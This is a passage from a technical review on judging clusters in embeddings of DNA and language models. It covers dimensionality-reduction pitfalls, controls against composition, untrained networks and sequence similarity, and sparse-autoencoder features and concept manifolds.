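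Papers with tasks in the first group mostly used a suitable method, but papers that judged distances between clusters or did one of the other three tasks used one much less often. t-SNE accounted for the most cases of misuse, and UMAP had the highest rate. The pattern was similar among papers published after Wattenberg and colleagues' 2016 guide to t-SNE. PCA and multidimensional scaling were misused too, in about half of the papers that used them.

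These figures depend on a coarse rule. Jeon and colleagues judged suitability by method alone and ignored the settings, which few papers reported. Some of their judgements are also debatable. They rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers, but in Bergam and colleagues' financial data, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest.

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use the maps, and the answers suggest why the misuse persists. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture with well-separated groups, and four of them did not understand what the settings did. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations. Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise anything else. In separate interviews, five of eight specialists in dimensionality reduction partly blamed the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, since alternatives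 are harder to find and run. The samples are small, but the hand-tuning is worrying for anyone reading published maps.

Jeon and colleagues suggest densMAP and UMATO for tasks that need both neighbours and larger distances. On the worm embryo cells, the distortions package flagged fewer broken neighbourhoods for densMAP than for UMAP, and the stretching was more even. But on Poorna and Cicerone's clothing images, more points lost all their original neighbours with densMAP. UMATO first arranges a small set of representative points to get the overall layout right, then fits the other points around them, which loses some local accuracy. With either method, the distance between two clusters still needs to be computed from the original vectors.

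### Whether to publish the maps

In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) accepts UMAP for exploration but objects to presenting its maps as results. In one demonstration, UMAP showed separate groups in 100 random points drawn from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, and the map changed with each new sample.

A second demonstration concerns human ancestry. A paper from the All of Us project, a large US health study, had included a UMAP map of genetic data in which people formed clusters that seemed to match racial and ethnic groups. Irizarry applied UMAP to public data from British, Spanish, Nigerian, African American and Puerto Rican people. It placed African Americans and Puerto Ricans in two distinct clusters, with some people from each group in the other's cluster. On a PCA plot of the same data, most people from these two groups lay between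 the European and West African groups, with no clear gap.

PCA can hide real groups, as it largely did with DNABERT-2's promoters, but here the history of mixed ancestry should produce a continuum. Anyone can also inspect how much each genetic variant contributes to the PCA axis.

Chari and Pachter go further and reject using the maps even for exploration. They argue that a user who doesn't know which features of a map are real has to explore the method and the data at the same time, and tends to keep the map that fits their expectations. The interviews partly support this objection.

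Lause and colleagues, like de Bodt and colleagues, defend maps as a source of hypotheses to test in the original data, such as that one cluster is separate or that two are related. They agree with Chari and Pachter that nobody should use map coordinates for quantitative analysis. This defence seems right for private exploration, where a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. Readers of a published map may accept a false lead unless the paper also reports the checks.

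A simpler display would be enough for many claims. Chari and Pachter recommend showing relationships between groups with trees or other diagrams built from the original distances. For the six groups of organisms on the GENERator map, a table of the 15 average distances between groups and the six average distances within them would show how well separated the groups are.

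## Testing clusters against known labels and simpler explanations

A cluster that is stable and separate in the original space has no biological meaning until someone compares it with what is known about its sequences. For DNA, researchers usually compare it with a genome annotation, a file that records the locations of genes, introns and repeats. If the cluster matches one of these labels, the model may have learned the distinction during training. But the match may also come from base counts, the design of the network or near-identical sequences.

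### GPN, from eight clusters to a probe

Work on the plant DNA model GPN shows how to make such a comparison stricter. Benegas, Batra and Song trained the first version on the genome of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that biologists use as a model plant (*DNA language models are powerful zero-shot predictors of non-coding variant effects*, 2022). GPN reads 512 bases at a time and gives each base a vector of 512 numbers. It uses convolutions, which mix information between nearby positions, instead of attention.

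For the clustering, they took a million bases from a chromosome that they had kept out of the training data. They averaged the vectors of the two strands and then averaged over windows of 30 bases, which gives about 33,000 windows. They left out windows with mixed annotation, such as half coding sequence and half intron. The Leiden algorithm then found eight clusters:

| Cluster | Main content |
|---|---|
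| 0 | Intergenic DNA |
| 1 | Coding sequence |
| 2 | Introns |
| 3 | 3′ untranslated regions (after the coding part of a gene) |
| 4 | 5′ untranslated regions (before the coding part) |
| 5 | Coding sequence, with many genes for protein kinases |
| 6 | Intergenic DNA, much of it repeats |
| 7 | Intergenic DNA close to the start of genes |

Neither GPN nor Leiden used the annotation, so the match is striking. But two features of the set-up probably made it look cleaner than it was. Leaving out the mixed windows removed the points most likely to lie between clusters. Neighbouring windows also share most of their surrounding sequence. If GPN takes in 512 bases centred on each window, two adjacent windows have 482 of those bases in common. A window's nearest neighbours in the graph may therefore be the next windows along the chromosome, which usually have the same label. Removing links between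 windows less than, say, 1,000 bases apart would show how much this affects the match.

Benegas (2023), in *Computational and Machine Learning Methods for Understanding Gene Regulation and Variant Effects*, describes a later version, trained on *Arabidopsis* and seven related species. Benegas again uses UMAP to map the embeddings, now for 100-base windows from the whole genome, but the main evidence comes from a probe, a logistic regression that predicts each window's label from its averaged embedding. To predict the labels on one chromosome, Benegas trains the probe on all the others. This prevents adjacent windows from being split between training and test data, although copies of a gene or repeat on different chromosomes can still help the probe.

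Benegas ran the same test on k-mer counts. The table gives the share of windows that the probe labelled correctly in its worst and best classes:

| Input to the probe | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|
| GPN embeddings | 51% (non-coding RNA) | 96% (coding sequence) |
| 3-mer counts | 8% | 70% |
| 6-mer counts | 15% | 67% |

There are six or seven classes, so guessing would get about 15 per cent right. The probe measures how well each class separates, which the colours in the plot only suggest, and the baseline gives each score a point of comparison. The 3-mer counts scored at most 70 per cent on any class, so GPN beat them on coding sequence by at least 26 percentage points. The ranges do not show the size of the gap for non-coding RNA.

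The probe scored only 51 per cent on non-coding RNA, which it mostly confused with intergenic DNA. Benegas partly attributes this confusion to errors in the annotation. The review *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* quotes the stronger result of 96 per cent and mentions non-coding RNAs in the same sentence, but omits the 51 per cent.

These percentages also don't measure how often a predicted label is right. Benegas weighted the classes so that rare ones counted as much as common ones, which encourages the probe to predict rare labels. Suppose there are 100,000 intergenic windows and 1,000 non-coding RNA windows, and the probe labels 10 per cent of the intergenic windows and 51 per cent of the non-coding RNA windows as non-coding RNA. It then applies that label 10,510 times and is right 510 times, or about 5 per cent of the time.

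High probe accuracy does not imply clusters either. For example, if two equally large classes in 512 dimensions have a variance of 1 in every coordinate and centres 3.5 apart, a probe can reach 96 per cent accuracy. But two points from the same class are typically 32.0 apart and two from different classes 32.2, so the silhouette score is only about 0.006. The labels let the probe find the one direction that separates the classes, whereas a clustering algorithm has to use all 512 dimensions. The first version of GPN is therefore better evidence that groups exist, while the second is better evidence of what information the embeddings contain.

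### Naming clusters and colouring maps

The simplest way to name a cluster is by its most common label, as Benegas and colleagues did with the five largest. This favours common labels. If half of all windows are intergenic, a cluster can have an intergenic majority and still contain most of the promoters. Researchers therefore also compute enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the cluster with the label) / (share of the whole sample with the label)

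Suppose 100 of 2,000 windows lie in promoters, and a cluster of 200 windows contains 40 of them. The enrichment is 0.20/0.05 = 4. Calling this the "promoter cluster" would be misleading, because 80 per cent of its windows lie outside promoters.

Fisher's exact test, the usual test of enrichment, would give a tiny p-value here, but it assumes that the windows are independent. If the 40 windows come from four promoters of 300 bases each, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 40. The analyst can instead slide the whole annotation along the chromosome by a random distance, which keeps the runs of adjacent labels intact, and compute the enrichment again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often an enrichment of 4 or more arises by chance.

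Benegas and colleagues tested cluster 5 by gene rather than by window, which avoids most of this problem. Genes in cluster 5 were more often involved in protein kinase activity than genes in cluster 1 (p = 0.0057 after correction for multiple tests). But kinase genes are not independent either, because many arose as copies of one another.

The more annotations a researcher tries, the more likely one is to fit a cluster. Benegas and colleagues described eight clusters using gene regions, repeats, distance to the start of genes and gene function. This is reasonable for exploration, but cluster names found this way need testing on another part of the genome.

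Colouring a map by known labels makes it even easier to find a match, because the viewer sees the colours and islands together and tends to notice where they agree. An island with two colours can be read as a biological similarity between the two classes, and a colour spread over two islands as a subtype. *Benchmarking DNA large language models on quadruplexes* is a typical example. It uses fine-tuned models to make UMAP maps of quadruplexes, which are four-stranded DNA structures. It describes the quadruplexes in promoters and enhancers as relatively well clustered and notes that the classes overlap more in some models than in others. It also describes the clusters from transformer models as denser and more compact, although UMAP does not preserve density.

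A viewer can guard against this by outlining the groups on a grey map before adding the colours. The viewer can also colour the same map by the share of G and C bases, by sequence length and by source database. If one of these matches the groups as well as the biological label does, the map cannot show which of the two the model represents.

#### The GENERator map

Wu and colleagues judged their GENERator maps of six groups of organisms by eye, looking at how separate and cohesive the clusters were. They made four maps from the final vector of the last token in each segment, using models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and segments of 16,000 and 96,000 bases. An ARI or a silhouette score in the original space would have allowed a comparison with other representations.

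They argue that the model has learned about evolutionary relatedness, but the six labels (protozoa, fungi, plants, invertebrates, mammals and other vertebrates) are a poor test of that. Neither protozoa nor invertebrates form a single branch of the evolutionary tree. Sea urchins, for example, are more closely related to humans than to insects. A map that followed evolution closely should divide some of these groups and place some invertebrates nearer to the vertebrates. The six tidy clusters may therefore also reflect something else, such as base composition or the model's memorization of its training genomes, which came from the same database.

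### Why composition is a rival explanation

Composition means how often a sequence contains each base or short subsequence, regardless of order. It can produce clusters in averaged embeddings for a simple mathematical reason. If each token w always had the same final vector e(w), whatever its surroundings, the average over a sequence would be

z = Σ_w f_w e(w)

where f_w is the share of the sequence's tokens that are w. The embedding would then be nothing more than a weighted sum of token frequencies. Real models also use context, so this is only part of the embedding, but it can be a large part.

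Composition differs between kinds of DNA. In *Seven Clusters In Genomic Triplet Distributions* (2003), Gorban, Zinovyev and Popova found clear clusters without a neural network. They moved a window along a genome, cut each window into consecutive triplets, and counted how often each of the 64 triplets occurred. They standardised the counts and plotted them with PCA. In several genomes, the windows formed seven clusters.

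Six of the clusters are coding sequence. A cell reads a gene in triplets called codons, but a window can start at any of the three positions in a codon. The sequence ATGGCCTATAAA gives ATG, GCC, TAT and AAA when the count starts at the start of a codon, and TGG, CCT and ATA when it starts one base later. Genes use some codons far more than others, so each of the three starting positions gives a different set of triplet counts. A gene can lie on either strand, which doubles the three clusters to six. Non-coding DNA has no codons, so its counts hardly depend on the starting position, and it forms the seventh cluster in the middle.

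Gorban and colleagues ran k-means on the 64 counts and labelled everything outside the middle cluster as coding. In the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, about 97 per cent of the bases labelled as coding really were. On a chromosome from baker's yeast, the seven clusters were hard to see in two dimensions because two groups of three lay on parallel planes, one behind the other.

A map that separates coding from non-coding DNA is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what a gene is. But the result from Gorban and colleagues does not apply directly to plants or humans, because they studied compact genomes, where much of the DNA is coding. Their method also needed windows of at least about 100 bases. GPN's windows were 30 and later 100 bases long, and even a 100-base window contains only 33 consecutive triplets, so the triplet counts are noisy.

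The triplet study also suggests that GPN's k-mer baseline was weaker than it could have been. Counts of k-mers usually include overlapping subsequences, which mixes the three starting positions. Gorban and colleagues measured the effect of this mixing in *H. pylori*. The triplet counts of coding sequence were 0.29 away from those of a random mixture of the same bases, on a symmetrical version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Averaging over the three starting positions reduced the distance to 0.08.

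GPN tracks codon positions. Benegas measured its perplexity when predicting a hidden base, meaning the effective number of bases it chooses between. The median was 2.44 at the first position of a codon, 2.24 at the second and 2.79 at the third. A change at the third position often leaves the protein unaffected. A baseline that counts triplets separately for each starting position would show how much of GPN's advantage comes from tracking codon positions alone. GPN's vectors can also reflect DNA outside the 100-base window, so a fair baseline should count k-mers in all the DNA the model reads.

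#### Composition beats trained models at clustering species

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *DNABERT-S*, provide a direct clustering test. They used 12 datasets of DNA from microbes, with 100 sequences per species, and ran k-means with the correct number of species. The baseline was a list of 256 numbers, the frequencies of all 4-mers. These are the average ARIs:

| Representation | ARI with species |
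|---|---|
| DNABERT-S, trained to group species | 0.54 |
| 4-mer frequencies | 0.26 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.20 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.14 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.06 |

The three models that had only learned to predict DNA did worse than the counts overall, though HyenaDNA came close on the datasets from plant environments and did slightly better on two of them. Part of the gap may come from how the embeddings represent the two strands. When Zhou and colleagues trained DNABERT-2 to give a sequence and its opposite strand similar vectors, without any species labels, its ARI rose from 0.14 to 0.25. Coordinates with large values could also have distorted the k-means distances. The result for DNABERT-S shows that DNA contains more information about species than 4-mer frequencies capture, but that model needed species labels to learn to extract it.

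These results make composition a plausible explanation for the GENERator map. It would also explain why the clusters became clearer with longer segments. If bases were independent, the random error in a segment's composition would be about 2.4 times smaller at 96,000 bases than at 16,000, so groups with different compositions would overlap less. Composition explains less directly why the larger model gave clearer clusters. Running UMAP on 6-mer counts from the same segments would be an easy way to test this explanation.

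Even shorter subsequences can be enough for some tasks. *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics* (Tang, Somia and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether ten proteins bind to 200-base stretches of human DNA. For all of them except CTCF, a protein that helps organise DNA in the cell nucleus, a small network did about as well with the frequencies of pairs of bases as with the Nucleotide Transformer's summary token. A convolutional network that used the vectors of all the tokens did much better than either, so the summary token seems to lose information that the full set contains.

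*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) offers a reason why composition is so hard to beat. It argues that DNA contains too little information about its own hidden bases for models to predict them confidently, so models make little use of relationships between tokens. GPN's perplexities partly support this. The median was 3.24 in intergenic regions and introns, not far below the 4 that a model would get by guessing, but 1.02 to 1.03 at splice sites, where predictions were nearly certain. If the argument is right, embeddings should outperform composition most near strongly constrained signals such as splice sites.

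### What embeddings add to 6-mer counts

Civale and colleagues made the most thorough comparison with sequence composition. They tested five DNA models on 57 classification tasks, including ones for promoters, enhancers, splice sites and chemical marks on DNA. A baseline using only the frequencies of all 4,096 6-mers beat Evo2-1B on 52 tasks, DNABERT-2 on 44, HyenaDNA on 40, Caduceus on 26 and NTv3 on 13.

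A model could lose this contest and still know something that the counts miss. Civale and colleagues therefore also trained a random forest on the counts and the embedding together, and compared it with one trained on the counts alone. They scored both by the Matthews correlation:

| Model | Mean change from adding the embedding | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | +0.072 | 46 of 57 |
| Caduceus | +0.022 | 35 of 57 |
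| HyenaDNA | −0.016 | 18 of 57 |
| DNABERT-2 | −0.034 | 18 of 57 |
| Evo2-1B | −0.075 | 8 of 57 |

The values can be negative even though the forest still had all the information in the counts, because a random forest considers a random selection of inputs at each split. Evo2-1B's embedding adds 1,920 inputs to the 4,096 counts, so about a third of each selection comes from the embedding. If those inputs are less useful than the counts, the forest gets worse.

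NTv3's largest gains were on splice sites and promoters. Used alone, it scored 0.790 on splice acceptors (the sites where introns end), while the best k-mer counts scored 0.453. But on variants of the COVID-19 virus, the counts scored 0.694 and NTv3 scored 0.427. The splice-site result fits the idea that embeddings help most where the order of bases is tightly constrained.

NTv3's lead over k-mer counts also held with a linear classifier and a small neural network. The order of the middle models is less certain. In the paper's table of individual results, HyenaDNA beats the best k-mer counts on more than 30 tasks and Caduceus beats them on three, but the summary gives 8 for HyenaDNA and 25 for Caduceus. The two columns may have been swapped, though that would not explain the whole difference. All the tasks come from one benchmark, and its training and test sets may contain overlapping DNA.

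#### Shuffling the order but keeping the counts

Civale and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings depend on the order of the bases by rearranging each sequence without changing its 6-mer counts. For example, AGACA and ACAGA both contain the pairs AG, GA, AC and CA. For 6-mers, a program builds a graph in which each 5-mer is a node and each occurrence of a 6-mer is an arrow from its first five bases to its last five. Any path that uses every arrow once gives a sequence with the same 6-mer counts.

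The 6-mer baseline cannot change under this shuffle, so a drop in performance must come from order. Civale and colleagues measured the drop with the original classifier and again after retraining it on the shuffled sequences:

| Model | Drop with the original classifier | Drop after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

The retrained figures are more reliable, because shuffling can also produce embeddings unlike any the original classifier had seen. NTv3 did worse on 53 of the 57 tasks even after retraining. HyenaDNA was also sensitive to order, but its embeddings did no better than the counts, so sensitivity to order is not enough to make an embedding useful. The drops may be underestimates, because some short sequences cannot be rearranged without changing their 6-mers, and Civale and colleagues left those unchanged.

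#### What this implies for clusters

All of these tests are supervised and none involved clustering, so even for NTv3 they do not show that clusters reflect anything beyond composition. Clusters depend mostly on the embedding directions that contribute most to distance, and those directions may mostly reflect composition.

Civale and colleagues measured how well a linear formula could predict each coordinate of an embedding from the 6-mer counts. The share of variance it predicted in held-out sequences, averaged over coordinates, had a median of 0.75 for HyenaDNA, 0.71 for Caduceus, 0.51 for NTv3, and below 0.2 for DNABERT-2 and Evo2-1B. So about half of the variation in a typical NTv3 coordinate follows composition, although NTv3 clearly contains information beyond composition. DNABERT-2 and Evo2-1B added nothing useful to the counts, so their low values don't indicate richer knowledge.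 The rest of their variation may be noise or a more complicated function of composition.

The results also do not show that composition causes a particular cluster in HyenaDNA or Evo2-1B. A model can rearrange composition information so that groups stand out in its embeddings but not in the raw counts. Training may then have produced the cluster, but the cluster would still not be good evidence of gene structure.

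Analysts can adapt the shuffles to test clusters. Suppose Leiden finds a cluster of 500 promoters. An analyst shuffles each promoter while preserving its 6-mer counts, embeds the result, and finds its nearest neighbors among the original sequences, excluding the promoter it came from. If 450 of the shuffled promoters land among the cluster's members, 6-mer composition is enough to explain most of the cluster. If only 50 do, either the cluster depends on the order of the 6-mers, or the shuffled sequences are so unusual that the model places them all in a separate region. Shuffling the non-promoters too would distinguish these explanations, because under the second they would land in that region as well.

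### Comparing with an untrained network

A k-mer baseline replaces the network with a simpler method, while the untrained control uses the same network with random weights. If the untrained network produces clusters as clear as the trained network's, they come from the sequences and the architecture rather than from training. This is plausible because averaging preserves differences in composition even when the weights are random.

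For DNA, *Genomic Foundationless Models* compared seven models with randomly initialised copies on 52 tasks. The random copies were surprisingly strong baselines, and those that read single bases often matched or beat larger trained models with longer tokens. Models with merged tokens, as in byte pair encoding, seemed to gain more from training. The tasks measure prediction, so the gains from training could be smaller or larger for clustering.

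Models of brain recordings show how much the answer can vary. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested two models, REVE and BIOT, on electrical recordings from the scalp. The scores are AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Model and task | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| REVE, frontotemporal dementia | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| BIOT, frontotemporal dementia | 0.687 | 0.633 |
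| BIOT, healthy controls | 0.836 | 0.835 |

Training contributed almost nothing to BIOT's score of 0.836, although it looks like the best result in the table. A researcher who saw only the scores after training would probably misjudge which model had learned the most.

One random copy of the model is not enough. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sensibly uses five random copies of each model and processes the trained and random versions the same way. For clustering, that means using the same layer, pooling, scaling, neighbour-graph settings and resolution. However, a resolution chosen to suit the trained embeddings may give the random ones far more or fewer clusters, so it is fairer to compare them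 at the same number of clusters.

Even if a trained model clearly outperforms one with random weights, training may only have taught it to represent composition more sharply. The untrained control therefore complements the k-mer baseline but cannot replace it.

### Comparing with plain sequence similarity

Protein embeddings have a problem similar to the composition problem. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor often have similar sequences and similar functions, so if a protein model's embeddings form a cluster of kinases, the model may represent what kinases do, or it may have put similar amino acid sequences close together. The same ambiguity applies to the kinase genes in GPN's cluster 5, because related genes also have similar DNA.

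The control is sequence alignment, which lines up two sequences, with gaps if necessary, and measures how similar they are. For example, MKTAYIAK and MKSAYLAK match at six of eight positions, so they are 75 per cent identical. The analyst can build a neighbour graph from alignment scores instead of embeddings, run Leiden on it, and compare both sets of clusters with the known functions.

Suppose a sample contains 300 proteins with each of two functions. If the embedding clusters have an ARI of 0.90 with the functions and the alignment clusters 0.88, the model has added little. Proteins with the same function but no obvious sequence similarity are more revealing. Below about 25 per cent identity, alignment often cannot distinguish distant relatives from unrelated proteins, so the analyst can remove every link between proteins more similar than that and examine the rest. If 80 per cent of the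 remaining links join proteins with the same function, when chance would give 50 per cent, sequence similarity is no longer a good explanation.

In a related comparison for DNA, Zhou and colleagues classified sequences by species using the nearest DNABERT-S embeddings, with only a small part of each genome as reference. This did slightly better than MMseqs2, an alignment program that had the complete genomes. Because alignment alone was nearly as accurate, a cluster of DNABERT-S embeddings could correspond closely to groups that alignment would find.

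### The controls in order

It makes sense to run the cheapest controls first, because any of them may explain the cluster and make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Choose the labels before looking at a coloured map.** Compute the ARI between the labels and the clusters in the original space, then repeat it with shifted annotations or, for unrelated sequences, shuffled labels. If the real value lies within the range of the repeats, there is no match to explain.

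2. **Check length, padding, GC content, strand and data source.** See how well each of these predicts cluster membership. If one does, draw a new sample in which the classes have the same distribution of that property, and cluster again.

3. **Remove near-copies and compare with alignment.** For DNA windows, also remove links between windows that lie close together on a chromosome. A cluster that disappears reflected shared sequence or shared surroundings.

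4. **Cluster the k-mer counts.** Use the same sequences and give the baseline all the DNA that the model read. Try several values of k, and for coding DNA count the three codon positions separately. Small k suits short windows, since a 100-base window contains only 95 overlapping 6-mers, spread over 4,096 possible ones.

5. **Embed the sequences with at least five untrained copies of the model.** Report the range of their ARIs beside the trained model's. Training deserves credit only for the part of the match that lies clearly above that range.

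6. **Shuffle the sequences while preserving their k-mers.** This takes another full run of the model, so it is best kept for clusters that have passed the other tests. If the shuffled sequences leave the cluster and don't simply gather in a region of their own, the cluster depends on the order of the bases, and it is worth testing whether the model uses that information in its predictions.

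## Whether clusters correspond to features the model uses

A cluster is a region of the original space that contains similar inputs, whereas a feature is usually taken to be a direction in that space, which even inputs that differ in almost every other way can share. A later layer can compute how far any input lies along a direction with one weighted sum, but a clustering algorithm compares whole vectors. A cluster that passes all the controls so far may therefore not match any feature the model uses, and the model may rely on features that don't form clusters.

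### When a strong feature hides a weak one

Suppose a DNA model represents three independent yes-or-no features of a window: whether it comes from an animal rather than a plant, whether it contains coding sequence, and whether it contains a binding site for a certain protein. A "yes" moves the embedding along that feature's own direction, at right angles to the other two, by 12 units for animal, 3 for coding sequence and 1 for the binding site. Everything else about the window adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 other directions.

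Two windows that agree on all three features are typically √(2 × 100) = 14.1 apart. Disagreeing on a feature adds the square of its strength under the root. For 2,000 windows with 15 neighbours each, a rough calculation gives these results:

| Feature | Strength | Typical distance if two windows disagree on it alone | Neighbours that agree on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | 12 | 18.5 | 100% |
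| Coding sequence | 3 | 14.5 | about 75% |
| Binding site | 1 | 14.2 | about 53% |

A map of these windows would show one cluster of animal windows and one of plant windows. Coding windows might be more common in some parts of each cluster, but windows with the binding site would be spread almost evenly across both, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Keeping only the first 50 principal components would remove the binding site altogether, because its direction has a variance of 0.25, while each of the 100 random directions has a variance of 1.

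The coordinate along the binding-site direction is always exactly 0 or 1, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 could still classify every window correctly. The model's next layer can read the same coordinate just as easily. If binding sites help to predict the bases around them, this feature may matter more to the model's predictions than the one that splits the map.

Clusters match features less well as the number of features grows. Twenty independent yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so few of 10,000 windows would share a combination with another window.

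### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

To look for directions instead of regions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary:

zⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction of length 1, and zⱼ measures how active that feature is for the input. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

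‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the zⱼ at zero. The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has dimensions, because models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) describes a dictionary of 8,192 directions for one layer of HyenaDNA, 32 times the number of dimensions. It compares the features with annotated protein-binding sites on human chromosome 14. Such a match is a correlation, like a match between a cluster and an annotation.

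Sparse autoencoders can miss weak features too. If a feature of strength s has a direction at right angles to all the others, the best activation z minimises (s − z)² + λz, which gives z = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, the three features in the example would get activations of 11, 2 and 0, so including the binding site in the dictionary would not reduce the loss.

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how features relate to clusters in Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model. In their autoencoder, each feature is either on or off, and training discourages features from being on too often or varying together. To score a feature, they asked GPT-4.1 or its smaller version to describe what five tokens that activate it have in common, and then to judge whether other such tokens fit the description.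 A feature for parts of the body scored 1. Another feature, which responded to word pieces ending in "em", scored 0 after the GPT model wrongly described it as being about trembling.

Cho and colleagues then chose three high-scoring and three low-scoring features. For each feature, they used UMAP to map the vectors of all tokens in the sentences where it was active. Tokens that activated a high-scoring feature formed clear clusters, while those that activated a low-scoring feature were dispersed. They conclude that the low-scoring features are real but lie in finer structure, where tokens resemble one another only along certain directions.

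This is what we would expect from the three-feature example, but six features are a small sample. The high-scoring features they describe respond to particular words or kinds of word, such as "can" and "could". The vectors for these words are similar before the first layer, so the clusters may partly reflect the words themselves. A feature can also score 0 because it has no meaning. If the pattern holds generally, maps of inputs miss many features, since about 2,150 of the 6,120 active features in the layer they examined scored 0.

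### Mapping the directions themselves

Researchers also make maps in which each point is a direction from the dictionary instead of an input. The practice goes back to the interactive feature maps that the AI company Anthropic published with its interpretability reports in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic found that related features tend to have similar directions and so form clusters.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) studied models that detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. They ran UMAP on the dictionary directions and labelled each with the topic for which it was most active on average. Every direction therefore got a topic, even if it was about equally active for several. They treated the map as exploratory and used cosine distance to measure how well the topics separate.

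If two points are close on such a map, and the map has not distorted their distance, the two features change the model's activations in similar ways when active. A cluster on the map is therefore a group of similar directions rather than similar sequences, and its features need not be active for the same inputs.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses UMAP to map the features of the language model Gemma-2-2b, 16,384 per layer, by their written descriptions. A language model wrote a short description of each feature from the passages that activate it most, and a separate text model embeds the descriptions for UMAP. Features with similar descriptions therefore appear close together, even if their directions are unrelated.

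Any error in a description therefore affects the map. One feature, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics", lay near features about the environment, but it was also active for "plant" meaning a factory. Several other features were active for names such as Superman and Batman, but three of the clusters containing them were labelled "technical", "medical" and "scientific". At least one of these features responded to a mix of unrelated subjects.

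*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that selects features whose descriptions match a curated list, such as 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, and then uses UMAP to place those features by their directions. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in the early layers of Gemma-2-2b and more separate in the later ones. Because the positions do not depend on the descriptions, this change is some evidence about the model. UMAP can still distort distances, and it misrepresented how close two features about music albums were, although they were nearest neighbours in the original space. The tool therefore also draws a graph of overlapping neighbourhoods that it computes before the projection.

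Clusters on a map of directions can also come from the statistics of the text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia, so each feature is a known word. When the network had to compress the words into 200 numbers, a UMAP map of their directions showed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. With 800 numbers the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training penalised large weights. Words that often occur together can share directions with little error, so the clusters depended on the constraints on the network as well as on the words.

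The dictionary also varies between training runs, and Yan and colleagues list this instability among the reasons to doubt sparse autoencoders. Before drawing conclusions from a cluster of directions, a researcher can train a second autoencoder from a different seed and find the closest match to each direction. If 18 of the 20 directions in a cluster have a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9, the cluster is probably not an accident of one run, though it may be if only three do.

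### Circles and curves

Some concepts are captured by neither a single direction nor a set of clusters. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a unit circle. Projecting the circle onto any single direction can give days on opposite sides similar values. Along the direction that points to Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62. A clustering algorithm might find seven groups or only one, but neither result would show the order of the days.

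In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues clustered the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and rebuilt language model activations from one cluster at a time. Some of the rebuilt activations formed circles of days or months. The researchers then changed the position on the circle inside a model while it worked out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday, and this changed its answers. The intervention showed that the model used the feature that clustering had suggested.

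The shape alone would have been weaker evidence, because a network can learn a circle of months from the text without doing any arithmetic with it. Prieto and colleagues point out that January shares passages with February and December more often than with August. When they ran PCA on a record of which months occur in which passages, without using a network, the months already formed a circle. Composition poses the same problem for clusters of DNA.

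They compared this with two networks whose training data had no such correlations. One learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The other learned the relative positions of US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The first network represented numbers on circles, and the second represented each city's coordinates. Prieto and colleagues then removed either these directions or everything else, which was over 90 per cent of the dimensions:

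| Network | Accuracy before | Only these directions kept | These directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 94% | 3% |
| City positions | 98% | 93% | 22% |

Both networks depend on the directions. Removing most of the other dimensions did little harm, so general damage probably doesn't explain the losses in the last column.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked whether sparse autoencoders can represent concept manifolds, which are curves or surfaces along which a concept varies smoothly, such as a circle of days or a curve of temperatures. They found several of these manifolds in layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

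An autoencoder could represent a circle with a few directions that span its plane and are active for every day. It could also cover the circle with many features, each active only for a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs and found an inefficient mixture of the two, in which rebuilding a manifold took many more features than the manifold had dimensions. In the manifold for years, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

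A map of directions can easily scatter such a set. Two directions that span the plane of a circle can be at right angles, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0, the same as two unrelated features. Features for opposite sides of the circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit the model

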